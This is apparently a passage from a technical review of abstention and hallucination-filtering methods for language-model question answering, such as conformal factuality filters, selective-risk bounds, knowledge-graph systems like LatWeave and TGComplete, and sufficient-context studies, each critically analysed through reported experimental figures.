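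The filter raised the share of GPT-4 responses without a wrong claim from 30% to 80% on biographies, from 78% to 93% on Natural Questions (a set of real search queries), and from 75% to 95% on mathematics problems. It removed fewer than half of the claims.

Stricter targets need more calibration data. With 30 calibration responses, a 95% target selects position 30 in the sorted sample, so the cutoff is the largest value and depends on a single response. A 97% target would need position 31, which doesn't exist, so the cutoff is infinite and the filter drops everything.

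### Error-free because empty

When a filter removes every claim from a response, the response contains no wrong claim, so it counts as error-free. A filter could empty 90% of responses, leave a wrong claim in half of the rest, and still meet a target of 95% error-free responses.

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found something close to this. Their system makes up to three searches, each of which can build on what the previous ones found. They took 60 questions from each of three public question sets and ran two models on them, splitting the 60 responses into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing in 100 different ways. At the 95% target, between 95.80% and 97.20% of responses had no unsupported claim, compared with 55.60% to 76.03% before filtering. But only 9.70% to 51.40% of responses still said anything. The results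 for GPT-4o-mini show how much depends on the questions:

| Target | Natural Questions: not empty | Fully supported, if not empty | TriviaQA: not empty | Fully supported, if not empty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 64.60% | 70.28% | 92.57% | 80.71% |
| 90% | 31.97% | 73.89% | 78.03% | 89.51% |
| 95% | 9.70% | 71.72% | 48.43% | 95.05% |

The stricter filter selected better responses on TriviaQA, but on Natural Questions it met the stricter target almost entirely by emptying more responses. The last figure for Natural Questions is also unreliable because only about three of the 30 test responses (9.70%) were not empty. That figure is an average of the shares in separate splits. Pooling the splits gives (96.43 − 90.30)/9.70, or about 63%, where 96.43% is the overall error-free rate and 90.30% is the share of empty responses.

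The score may be part of the problem. It multiplies each passage's similarity to the question by its similarity to the claim and takes the highest product. A passage that places the museum in Torvik is also very similar to the claim that it stands in Brenvik, so that claim can score high even though the passage contradicts it.

In a follow-up, *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026), the model decides when to stop searching. With the newer GPT-6 Luna and the 95% target, the filter left 17.23% of the Natural Questions responses non-empty. Of those, 89.14% were fully supported, up from 65.33% without the filter. Each test set again had 30 questions, and the 100 splits again reused the same 60 responses, so repeating the split adds no evidence about other questions.

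*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) argues for reporting the share of non-empty responses, the error rate among them, and whether the remaining text is enough to answer the question. It also found that small models that judge whether a text implies a claim gave better scores than language models asked for their confidence, while using a fraction of the compute.

### Keeping or withholding the whole answer

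Removing individual claims from a mathematical argument can break it, because later steps depend on earlier ones. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) therefore accept or reject complete responses. A language model writes 20 responses to a question. A second model scores each claim assuming the earlier claims are right, and these scores are multiplied to give the response's score. The system then picks at random among the responses that pass a calibrated cutoff, with abstention as one more option.

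Abstention starts with a weight of 10%, and the 20 responses share the other 90% equally, at 4.5% each. If only two responses clear the cutoff, the system abstains with probability 0.10/(0.10 + 0.09), or about 53%. If all 20 clear it, the system still abstains 10% of the time.

The experiments used 682 biographies and 500 mathematics problems, with 50 test items in each of ten splits. Both the new method and Mohri and Hashimoto's filter kept the error rate within the target. In mathematics, the new method gave many more complete solutions than the filter at high targets. On the biographies, however, a judge model preferred the filter's heavily edited responses on average once abstentions counted, and the new method's non-abstaining responses were slightly more likely to contain a false claim.

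Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, fix the share of questions that the system answers and derive a lower limit on how many of those answers are right. Leaving out small corrections for sample size, the limit is

(share of right answers kept × accuracy before abstaining) / share of questions answered

If a model is right on 60% of questions, and the cutoff keeps 75% of its right answers while letting it answer half the questions, the limit is 0.75 × 0.60/0.50, or 90%. The weak point of the derivation is that it treats the model's accuracy on the calibration set, here 60%, as its true accuracy. With 100 calibration questions, the two can easily differ by five points. If the true accuracy is 55%, the limit falls to 82.5%.

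Their score measures how strongly the parts of the network that store facts affect the answer. On six datasets, with a tenth of each used for calibration and a tenth for testing, an average of 75.0% of the answers given were right, the highest rate among the methods they compared. By the rule at the start of this section, answering with that accuracy scores the same as abstaining when a mistake loses 3 points, and much worse when it loses 9.

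Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, limit selective risk, the share of wrong answers among those given, so abstentions can't improve the figure by counting as successes. For each possible cutoff, they take the error rate among the *m* calibration answers that pass it and add a margin for chance. One version of the margin is √(ln(1/δ)/(2*m*)), where δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. They then choose the most permissive cutoff whose total stays within the target.

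Suppose δ is 0.05 and the target error rate is 10%. A cutoff that lets through 200 answers, 10 of them wrong, has an observed error rate of 5% and a margin of 8.7%. The total is 13.7%, so the cutoff fails. With 800 answers, 40 of them wrong, the observed error rate is still 5% but the margin shrinks to 4.3%, so the cutoff passes with a total of 9.3%. If no cutoff passes, the method reports that the target is unattainable. This happened in all 100 splits when the target was 5% for Vicuna-7B, which got 41% of the questions in a commonsense test wrong.

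The theorem divides δ among a fixed list of cutoffs, because trying many cutoffs makes it more likely that one passes by luck. The published algorithm instead tests every observed score as a cutoff at the full δ, which the theorem does not cover. With the larger Vicuna-13B and a tighter margin, only 14 of 100 splits produced a cutoff for the 5% target, and the error rate in those 14 averaged 5.5%. One would expect a small excess like this from lucky cutoffs.

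### Sets of answers from a knowledge graph

*Towards Trustworthy Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to a knowledge graph, using a method called UAG (Uncertainty Aware Knowledge-Graph Reasoning). UAG starts from an entity in the question and follows relations outward, using one calibrated cutoff to select which relations to follow and another to select which entities become candidates. A language model then proposes answers from the paths, and UAG uses a third cutoff to remove candidates that are too unlike those answers.

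Errors at one stage carry over to the next, so allowing each stage the full target error rate could push the overall rate above the target. Ni and colleagues try many combinations of error rates for the three stages, use a statistical test on the calibration questions to discard those that might miss the overall target, and choose the remaining combination that returns the smallest sets. On two public datasets, with 1,628 and 3,531 test questions, UAG met its targets with sets about 40% smaller on average than those of competing methods.

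UAG's guarantee doesn't limit the share of wrong answers in the set it returns. Under the problem definition, every returned answer must be right, but in the proof, a set is an error only when *none* of its answers is right. When asked which religions people practice in Indonesia, UAG returned all four reference answers together with "The Religion of Java", which is a book, and "The Language of the Gods", another name for Sanskrit. This counts as a success, and so would a set with one right answer and five wrong ones. The user still has to work out which answers are right.

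### An average over similar questions

A 10% limit on errors applies to the average over all questions, so the error rate for a particular group of questions can be much higher. Suppose nine questions in ten concern famous museums and the rest concern obscure ones, and the system errs on 5% of the first group and 55% of the second. The overall rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%, which meets the limit, but someone who asks only about obscure museums gets a wrong answer more than half the time.

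Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration responses and a 10% target, the actual error rate varies across calibration sets with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. Dong and Shinnou's theorem is stronger in this respect because it holds for the particular cutoff in use with probability 1 − δ.

Both need later questions to resemble the calibration questions. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* found that conformal filtering held up poorly when the kind of question changed or irrelevant material interfered. For example, a museum's users might start asking about a new exhibition, and the old cutoff would not adjust to the change.

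### The labels decide what the limit means

The counting proof doesn't depend on what "wrong" means, so it works for any labels, and the resulting limit applies to whatever those labels measure. Mohri and Hashimoto state that the labels can come from experts, paid raters or an automated fact checker.

In the multi-hop experiments, Rehman and Yeh have a language model label each claim using the retrieved passages and a reference answer, and they count only "supported" as a success. Dong and Shinnou count a TriviaQA answer as correct if its similarity to the reference answer reaches 0.6, although two sentences that differ only in a date can be very similar. Neither study's percentage directly limits how many answers are false.

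Li and Song's proposition about calibrated scores, mentioned earlier for its 10% limit, makes the point exact. Let *s* be an answer's score and let *Y* equal 1 if the answer is correct by some external standard. If the score is calibrated and the system answers only when *s* is at least θ, then

P(*Y* = 0 | *s* ≥ θ) = E[1 − *s* | *s* ≥ θ] ≤ 1 − θ

If *Y* = 1 instead means "the passage supports the answer", the same bound holds, but it limits the share of unsupported answers rather than false ones. Suppose 100 answers have a score of 0.95, and the passages support 95 of them but only 80 are true. The score is perfectly calibrated for support, but 20% of the answers are false.

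For any system, the share of false answers satisfies

P(false) ≤ P(unsupported) + P(supported and false)

Calibration on support labels limits the share of answers that are unsupported, but not the share that are supported and false. Suppose 950 of 1,000 answers have support, but 95 of those repeat outdated facts, and 30 of the 50 unsupported answers are also false. Then 12.5% of all answers are false, even though the share of unsupported answers stays within a 5% limit. More calibration data of the same kind won't help, because answers that repeat outdated facts from their sources are still labeled "supported".

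### Labels from outside the source

These methods do not require support labels. Mohri and Hashimoto allow the reference to be as broad as "all facts accessible via Google", and they stress that the method needs few human labels. If people check the calibration claims against the world rather than the source, the same theorem limits false claims, including those that the source supports. This is an advantage over the proofs about knowledge graphs, which have to assume that the source is true.

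Checking whether each claim is true takes a lot of work. If 99 responses contain ten claims each, someone has to investigate all 990, including those the passage plainly states, because some of those are outdated. The labels can also become outdated, since one made in spring won't reflect a museum's move that summer, and people make labeling errors.

An outside reference can also be wrong. Emmenegger and colleagues label biographies by giving GPT-5.4 the person's Wikipedia article, so their limit applies to disagreement with GPT-5.4's reading of Wikipedia. Sometimes there is no single right set of labels. In *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025) use a related method to keep the important sentences of a document. They point out that a doctor and a hospital administrator would label the same clinical notes differently and get different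 cutoffs.

The most serious effect may be lost coverage. A score that measures only agreement with the source will be high for an outdated claim. Suppose that 10 of the 99 calibration responses contain an outdated, false claim with a score of 0.97 or more. Those ten rank 90th to 99th, so the cutoff for a 10% target is at least 0.97, and the filter drops nearly all claims, including true ones. To keep more of the true claims, the score must use information that separates current facts from outdated ones, such as the date of the passage or whether an independent source agrees.

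## Experiments with knowledge graphs

Researchers run systems on questions with known answers to measure how often they find the answer and how often they answer the question the user meant, because a proof of soundness doesn't show either. To test abstention, they often delete facts from a graph so that they know exactly what it lacks.

### Questions that a graph cannot answer

Many systems translate a question into a formal query and run it on the knowledge graph. Their designers long assumed that the graph could answer every question. When a query returns nothing, as can happen when a fact is missing from the graph, the older systems that *RetinaQA* (2024) uses for comparison run the next-best query instead of abstaining.

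Patidar, Faldu and colleagues (2022) built GrailQAbility, a test set that measures how systems handle missing facts, and described it in *Do I have the Knowledge to Answer?*. It has 50,507 questions about Freebase, a large public knowledge graph that is no longer updated. The researchers deleted parts of the graph until a third of the questions had no answer. They removed relations, entities and entity types as well as single facts, and favored obscure items, which real graphs are more likely to lack.

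A deletion can make a question unanswerable in two ways. If the Halden graph loses the relation "stands in", no valid query exists for the museum's town. If it loses only the triple about the museum, the query is still valid but returns nothing. Patidar and colleagues therefore graded the query as well as the answer. They retrained three systems with unanswerable questions and added confidence thresholds. The best system's answers then scored 91.3 out of 100 on the unanswerable questions, where the right response is "no answer", but its queries were correct for only 69.8% of them. Its score on answerable questions fell from 82.8 before these changes to 76.0.

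The gap between answer and query scores was largest for questions with missing facts. There, the system ReTraCk scored 71.7 for its answers and 10.8 for its queries, because it tended to report that no query was possible even though the relation was still in the graph. Someone who relied on that report would try to add a relation when only a fact was missing.

When a system fails to abstain, its answer can look well supported. One question was which football leagues share a league system with the Highland Football League, and it had seven answers in the original graph. After the relation for league systems was deleted, one model used the relation for sports instead and returned 152 leagues that play the same sport, only one of which was among the original seven. This is a traceable but incorrect answer, meaning a wrong answer that passes the check and a user can follow back to a triple. The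 graph lists all 152 leagues as playing football, so a user can find the mistake only by comparing the query with the question.

Restoring the missing parts of the knowledge graph would make every unanswerable question in GrailQAbility answerable. The dataset has no questions with false premises, such as one about which European university employs a researcher who works in America.

### Abstention built into the query

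Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Meet, Compare, or Abstain*, describe a system called LatWeave that treats an empty result as a reason to abstain. It works like this:

1. A language model reads the documents, without seeing any questions, and extracts facts. LatWeave stores a fact only if it comes with its source text.
2. LatWeave arranges the possible values of each property from general to specific. For species, "whale" comes under "mammal", which comes under "animal".
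3. A language model turns the user's question into a plan, which lists the constraints that an answer must satisfy.
4. Fixed operations run the plan without a language model. One finds everything that satisfies all the constraints, and another compares values, for example to decide which of two films is older.
5. If the constraints conflict or nothing satisfies them all, LatWeave abstains.

Suppose the only whale in the store lives in water. A search for aquatic mammals returns it, because a whale is a mammal. A search for terrestrial whales finds nothing, so LatWeave abstains.

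Ren and colleagues prove that adding constraints never turns an abstention into an answer. Let *S*(*C*) be the set of stored items that satisfy every constraint in a list *C*. Anything that satisfies a longer list *C*′ also satisfies the shorter list it extends:

if *C* ⊆ *C*′, then *S*(*C*′) ⊆ *S*(*C*)

If *S*(*C*) is empty, *S*(*C*′) must be empty too. The same argument works if a constraint becomes more specific, say from "mammal" to "whale".

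A bad plan can do harm by removing constraints, which the proposition doesn't cover. Suppose a user asks for the location of the museum that Mara Lind directs and that opened in 1931, and the store has no opening date for it. LatWeave should abstain, but if the planning model drops the date, the fixed operations will return "Torvik", with source text for every fact they used.

Requiring source text has a similar limit. It keeps out facts that a model recalls from memory without any passage, but it doesn't show that the model read the passage correctly. If the model misread a sentence, like the earlier one about the museum's archive, the store would contain both the error and the sentence.

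### LatWeave on a complete graph

MetaQA is a set of template-generated questions about films whose answers all come from a graph of 134,741 triples. Ren and colleagues loaded these triples directly, so no extraction model could lose or distort a fact. LatWeave's answers included at least one right answer for 99.75% of the 39,093 test questions, but exactly matched the reference answers for only 67%.

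Exact matches fell from 94% on questions that need one triple to 62% with two and 53% with three. Among the 14,834 questions with a single right answer, 83% of the returned sets matched, so for about one question in six the right answer came with at least one wrong answer. Ren and colleagues attribute the mismatches to one or two extra or wrong entities and call the low score an artifact of strict grading. That seems too generous, since a user who gets two names for a question with one answer has to find out which is right.

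One possible cause is that the plan returns to its starting point. If a user asks for other films by the director of a given film, a search from the film to the director and then to the director's films will also return the original film. The graph supports that path, but the user didn't ask for that film. This would also explain why the problem is much rarer with a single triple.

MetaQA can't test whether LatWeave abstains at the right times, because the graph contains an answer to every question. LatWeave returned nothing for 69 questions, so all 69 were mistakes.

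### LatWeave on facts extracted from text

In the other experiments, LatWeave had to build its store from documents. The results varied enormously.

| Test set | Questions | Share answered | Share of answers that match the reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 1,258 | 92.2% | 93.8% |
| HotpotQA | 741 | about 37% | 45.5% |
| IIRC | 130 | 2.3% | 1 of 3 |

The questions in 2WikiMultihopQA follow templates, which makes it easier to plan queries and to know which relations to extract. LatWeave also seems to have benefited from the training questions. Ren and colleagues say it needs no task training, yet removing a component called "train gold transfer" lowered exact matches on the development questions from 87.3% to 73.1%.

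HotpotQA has more varied questions, and its facts come from ordinary paragraphs. LatWeave answered about 275 of the 741 questions, and about 125 of those answers (roughly 45%) matched the reference. An ordinary retrieval system with the same documents matched the reference on 46.8% of all 741 questions. So LatWeave declined nearly two thirds of the questions, but its answers were no more accurate than those of a system without its safeguards. The questions it answered may have been harder than average, but the results contain no evidence of this.

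Exact matching can reject a correct answer because its wording differs, but that explains few of these errors. Ren and colleagues examined 1,437 wrong answers on the development questions. In 77% of them, the reference answer was not in the returned set, and only about 11% of the sets contained all of its main words. They attribute the missing answers to facts that the extraction model missed or cut at the wrong length, and to searches that ended at the wrong entity. The system should abstain when a fact is missing, but the search often found another stored fact that fitted the plan, and all of these wrong answers came with source text.

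IIRC tests abstention directly. People wrote its questions after reading only part of the relevant material, and for many of them the documents contain no answer. LatWeave's results on the 130 test questions were as follows:

| | Unanswerable questions | Answerable questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstained | 34 | 93 |
| Answered correctly | – | 1 |
| Answered wrongly | 1 | 1 |

Ren and colleagues emphasize that LatWeave declined 97.1% of the unanswerable questions. It also declined 97.9% of the answerable ones, so its abstentions do not indicate whether a question has an answer. Their "precision measure" multiplies the share of unanswerable questions that the system declined by one minus the share that it answered. Both factors equal 34/35, so the measure is (34/35)², or 0.9437. A program that always abstains would score 1. It would also score 0 to LatWeave's −1 on a scale that adds 1 point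 for a right answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one.

The test is small, but the results were similar on the 1,171 questions used for tuning. LatWeave correctly answered only 6 of 859 answerable questions and wrongly answered 5 of 312 unanswerable ones.

Ren and colleagues defend many of these abstentions, arguing that some questions need arithmetic, which LatWeave doesn't attempt, or compare things that its store doesn't contain. LatWeave declined 93 answerable questions. For 43 of them, the reference answer was missing from the store, but for the other 50 it was there and LatWeave failed to reach it. Abstaining on the 43 counts as a success only if the source is the extracted store. Users presumably care about the documents, which did contain the answers.

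### Keeping a language model on the graph's paths

LatWeave removes the language model from the answering step, whereas *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) keeps it there but restricts what it can write. The system collects all paths of up to two triples from the entities in the question and turns them into text. A language model then writes a path piece by piece. At each step, the system sets the probability of any piece that doesn't continue one of the collected paths to zero, so the model can write only paths that exist in the graph.

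The restriction applies only to the path. The model then proposes an answer freely, and a second, general-purpose model reads ten such paths with their proposed answers and writes the final answer, which does not have to lie on any of the paths.

Luo and colleagues report "zero reasoning hallucination" and a faithful reasoning ratio of 100%. They call reasoning faithful if the path is in the graph, and they calculate the ratio only over correctly answered questions. Since the restriction rules out paths outside the graph, the ratio could hardly have been lower. The restriction does not guarantee correct answers, however. They tested accuracy on WebQuestionsSP and the harder ComplexWebQuestions, two sets of questions about Freebase, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the final answers.

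| | WebQuestionsSP | ComplexWebQuestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithful reasoning, among correct answers | 100% | 100% |
| At least one right answer | 92.2% | 75.8% |
| F1, which also penalizes missing and extra answers | 74.1 | 61.7 |

For about a quarter of the harder questions, the system gave no right answer, even though every path it had written was in the graph.

A path can also lead to the right answer without proving it. When asked who the historian Niall Ferguson's wife is, the system followed one triple from Ferguson to a child and another from that child to a parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. She is his wife, but the path shows only that they have a child together. If the graph lists both parents, the same two relations also lead back to Ferguson himself. Wang and Wu's design would reject this inference because it requires a valid rule before treating a path as a fact.

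The restriction did improve the reasoning the system could show users. When Luo and colleagues removed it, accuracy on ComplexWebQuestions barely changed, but only 48.1% of the correct answers still had a path that existed in the graph. In one of their examples, the unrestricted model wrote that the football player JaMarcus Russell was born in Tampa and then correctly answered that he was from Mobile, Alabama, so it evidently didn't need the path to reach the answer.

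### Filling gaps with evidence from text

The graph alone can't show whether a missing triple is true, so a system has to find other evidence or abstain. An earlier method, Generate-on-Graph, has a language model supply the missing triple from memory and accepts whatever the model writes. In *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026) compare this method with their own system, TGComplete, which looks for the triple in Wikipedia articles and leaves the gap open if no candidate passes a check. TGComplete can search up to two more times, but it never lowers the check's threshold to let a candidate through.

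The check has three parts:

- **Conflict:** TGComplete rejects the candidate if the graph already gives a different value for a relation that allows only one, such as a place of birth.
- **Agreement:** The candidate gets a score between 0 and 1 that rises with the number of articles in which a passage mentions both entities.
- **Support:** A language model judges whether the passages support the candidate. "Yes" scores 1, "uncertain" scores 0.6 and "no" scores 0.

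Provided there is no conflict, TGComplete accepts the triple if

0.35 × agreement + 0.65 × support ≥ 0.5

The weights make the language model's judgement the main factor.

| Model's judgement | Contribution to the score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 0.65 | Always accepted |
| Uncertain | 0.39 | Accepted if agreement is at least about 0.31 |
| No | 0 | Never accepted |

A triple can thus get in when the model is unsure about it, if enough articles happen to mention both entities.

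Kang and colleagues randomly deleted triples needed for questions from WebQuestionsSP and ComplexWebQuestions, with a probability of 20% or 40%, and ran both systems on 300 questions in each of the four settings. Because they knew which triples they had deleted, they could check the additions. At 40% deletion, the results were:

| | Generate-on-Graph | TGComplete |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **ComplexWebQuestions** | | |
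| Triples accepted | 507 | 158 |
| Accepted triples that match a deleted one | 2.6% | 15.2% |
| Questions answered correctly | 39.3% | 38.3% |
| **WebQuestionsSP** | | |
| Triples accepted | 370 | 257 |
| Accepted triples that match a deleted one | 13.5% | 21.4% |
| Questions answered correctly | 64.0% | 68.3% |

TGComplete's additions matched more often, but about four in five still did not. Some of those may be true facts that Freebase never contained or expressed differently. Textual support was also weaker than one would expect after such a check, since a separate language model with stricter instructions found that the passages supported only 16.8% of the accepted triples on ComplexWebQuestions and 11.7% on WebQuestionsSP.

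Correct triples made up 24.4% of the check's rejections on ComplexWebQuestions and 50.2% on WebQuestionsSP. These percentages do not show whether the rejected triples were better than the accepted ones, because the precision figures count only exact matches with deleted triples. Elsewhere, Kang and colleagues also count a triple as correct if it is still in the graph.

### Correct facts without a supporting passage

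A search that reads only a few passages might overlook the support for a correct triple. To test this, Kang and colleagues took the correct triples the two systems had proposed and searched all 6,040 articles in their collection for any that mentioned both entities in a triple. A separate model then judged whether each article supported the triple. Depending on the system and the setting, they found no support for 76% to 96% of the correct triples.

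Many articles that mentioned both entities were irrelevant. For example, for the fact that people speak English in Cyprus, the two names occurred together only in a mention of James II of Cyprus. Freebase also contains much information that people rarely write in a single passage, such as identifiers and facts linked through an intermediate entry for an event. The search covered only this collection and required one article to contain all the support. Combining articles, or reading tables and the wider web, might find more support.

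In this setting, therefore, a system that requires a supporting passage will reject most correct facts. It is less clear whether the system will accept correct facts more often than incorrect ones. For Generate-on-Graph's triples on ComplexWebQuestions, a narrower search found no support for 96% of the correct triples and 96% of the incorrect ones. If support is equally common in both groups, finding it does not help distinguish correct triples from incorrect ones.

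Kang and colleagues argue that support is still a weak sign of correctness, and they credit the check for TGComplete's higher precision. But TGComplete also takes its candidates from text instead of a model's memory, so better candidates could explain the higher precision. They applied the same check to Generate-on-Graph's candidates, and it rejected 77% to 89% of them. For that experiment they report textual support and answer accuracy, but not the share of accepted triples that were correct, so the results don't show whether the check or better candidates raised TGComplete's precision.

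### Why accuracy did not measurably fall

TGComplete rejected many correct triples, but none of the four differences in accuracy between the two systems was statistically significant. With 300 questions per setting, though, a loss of several points could have gone unnoticed. On ComplexWebQuestions with 40% deletion, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 5.7 points to a gain of 3.3.

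Kang and colleagues looked at how each correct answer could be reached in the 40% settings. For TGComplete on ComplexWebQuestions, 66.1% of the correct answers could be reached through triples still in the graph. Another 29.6% could not be reached even with the added triples, so the language model must have supplied them directly. Only 4.3% depended on an added triple without a supporting passage, compared with 8.8% on WebQuestionsSP. Restoring every rejected triple would have made the right answer reachable for only 2.7% of TGComplete's wrong answers on ComplexWebQuestions and 5.3% on WebQuestionsSP.

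The rejected triples were thus mostly unnecessary, because the graph had another route to the answer or the model already knew it. This limits what the experiment shows about abstention, because TGComplete can decline to add a triple and still answer from memory. If it were required to answer only with support, it should have abstained on nearly three in ten of the ComplexWebQuestions questions it answered correctly. Two people who examined a sample of answers without knowing which system produced them could verify only 6.7% of TGComplete's and 5.0% of Generate-on-Graph's.

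### More answers at a similar error rate

A system sometimes abstains because its search missed material that the source contains. Wedge, Stutter and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Complex Question Answering using Simple Graph-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried to reduce these abstentions by adding a graph to an ordinary passage search. The graph records how Wikipedia articles divide into sections and paragraphs and how they link to each other, rather than facts about the world. A language model can use it to look up an article by title, read its headings and open the sections it needs.

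The experiment tested GPT-5.4 on 510 hard questions that people had written about Wikipedia. One question asks for every battle between the Dutch and the English in three wars, with the victor of each. The model's instructions were to answer "unknown" if it couldn't find the information. The table gives the median of three runs. An answer counts as right only if it is complete and contains nothing false.

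| | Passage search | Passage search and graph | No source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abstained | 363 | 177 | 35 |
| Right | 58 | 142 | 174 |
| Wrong or incomplete | 84 | 191 | 301 |
| Right answers as a share of answers given | 41% | 43% | 37% |

The graph cut abstentions by more than half and more than doubled the numbers of both right answers and wrong or incomplete ones, so selective risk barely changed. If incomplete answers without false claims count as right, the share of answers that were right fell slightly, from 65% to 61%. The reduction in hallucinations in the title is relative to the model without a source, which abstained far less often. That model also got the most questions right, probably because its training data included Wikipedia.

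Whether the graph helped depends on how heavily wrong or incomplete answers are penalized. It added 84 right answers and 107 wrong or incomplete ones. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong or incomplete one loses 1, the graph lowers the total score from −26 to −49. If a wrong or incomplete answer loses only half a point, the graph raises the total from 16 to 46.5.

An incomplete search can lead a system to give a false answer instead of abstaining. When the system was asked how many novels Ernest Hemingway wrote while living abroad and had only passage search, it found the right period but missed some of the novels, so its total was too low. With the graph tools, it answered correctly. The undercount is the same problem as counting Ines Falk's films from an incomplete graph.

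The improvement came mainly from finding the right sections of articles. The model hardly ever followed links between articles, and it never used a tool for finding the shortest path between two of them. The experiment can't show whether the remaining abstentions were justified, because Wedge and colleagues had removed the questions whose source articles were missing. A language model graded the answers. Neo4j, which makes the graph database used in the experiment, funded the work.

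### Reference answers from the same graph

MetaQA's reference answers come from the graph that LatWeave searched, and those of the Freebase question sets come from Freebase. Such a test can show whether a system reads questions correctly, finds the relevant triples and combines them properly, but not whether the triples are true. If the graph still places the Halden Museum in its old town, the test counts that answer as right and the new town as wrong.

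The effect on a reported error rate is easy to bound for questions with one true answer. Let *e* be the share of the system's answers that differ from the reference, and let *f* be the share of those questions whose reference answer is false. The share of answers that are actually false then lies between

|*e* − *f*| and *e* + *f*

With *e* at 6% and *f* at 5%, the real error rate could be from 1% to 11%. The lower end requires the system to give the true answer almost every time the reference is wrong. A system that takes its answers from the same graph will usually repeat the false reference instead, so the real rate is likely to be near the upper end. Both graphs and benchmark answers contain errors, so *f* is rarely zero.

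By deleting triples, researchers create questions whose expected answers they know but the graph no longer supports. This lets them distinguish unsupported answers from incorrect ones, which an ordinary test does not. Patidar and colleagues therefore graded their systems in two ways. The strict method accepted only "no answer" for an unanswerable question, while the lenient method also accepted the answer from the original graph. The lenient scores were higher, but partly because of lucky overlaps like the one league among the 152.

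Even then, "correct" means only that the answer matches the original graph. Kang and colleagues also tried 200 questions that require recent knowledge, including facts from 2025, where the graph's gaps came from changes in the world instead of random deletion. TGComplete answered 14.5% correctly and Generate-on-Graph 13.5%, far below their results with deleted triples. The questions were also harder in other ways, so the drop doesn't measure how much an outdated graph lowers accuracy. Measuring that would require two sets of reference answers to the same questions, one from the graph and one checked against current facts.

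## Experiments with documents

A search program returns its best matches even when none of them contains the fact needed to answer the question, and it does not flag that the fact is missing. For example, a search for the town where Mara Lind's museum stands could return an interview with Lind, a review of the museum's new wing and a history of its collection, none of which names the town.

### Sufficient context

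In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define passages as sufficient for a question if a plausible answer exists given the information in them. The sentence "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to determine which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes the passages sufficient.

The definition doesn't refer to a correct answer, so a system can apply it to questions whose answers nobody has checked. For the same reason, passages that give a false answer, such as the town where the Halden Museum used to be, count as sufficient.

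Joren and colleagues labeled 115 difficult sets of passages by hand. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, matched 93% of the labels. The table shows how three models of that time answered the same questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Sufficient passages** | | | |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 14.3% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 3.2% | 11.1% |
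| **Insufficient passages** | | | |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 36.5% | 53.8% |

Passages also made the models abstain less often. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question when it had no passages but only 18.6% of questions when it had some. Part of that drop is welcome, since many passages contain the answer, but the lower half of the table shows that the models also answered when the passages didn't contain it.

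On larger test sets, the best models were right on 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient passages. Some were yes-or-no questions that a model can guess, and in other cases the model supplied a missing step from memory. A system that abstained whenever the passages were insufficient would lose those right answers, so Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence in its own answer. Among the questions that the models answered, this raised the share of right answers by 2% to 10%, except for one model on one test set, where it made no difference. The combined rule can still give an answer that the passages don't support, because high confidence can outweigh a label of "insufficient".

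Rashtchian and Juan, two of the paper's authors, later described a Google product that keeps searching for sufficient context before it answers (*Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG*, 2026).

### Telling a model to abstain

The simplest way to get a model to abstain is to instruct it to. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, told 12 language models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. They tested each model on 300 questions with sufficient evidence and 300 without. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions without sufficient evidence and refused up to 29.7% of the questions that had it.

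| Model | Answered without sufficient evidence | Refused with sufficient evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM2-135M | 99.3% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 53.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.3% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.7% | 11.7% |
| Phi-4 | 40.0% | 18.3% |

Qwen3-14B answered fewer questions than the larger Qwen3-32B when the documents were insufficient, but it also refused more than twice as many when they were sufficient.

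All 12 models are small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and frontier models do better. *SAGE-QA* (2026) tested models on SQuAD 2.0, where each question comes with one paragraph. Frontier models answered 8.5% to 11.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 28.9% to 51.1% for open-weight models without extra training.

Searching more than once doesn't necessarily help a model abstain correctly. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash correctly abstained on 3.7% of unanswerable questions without a search, 71.3% with one search and 66.7% with repeated searches. Three other Gemini configurations also did worse with repeated searches than with one, perhaps because each search brings in more passages that resemble an answer.

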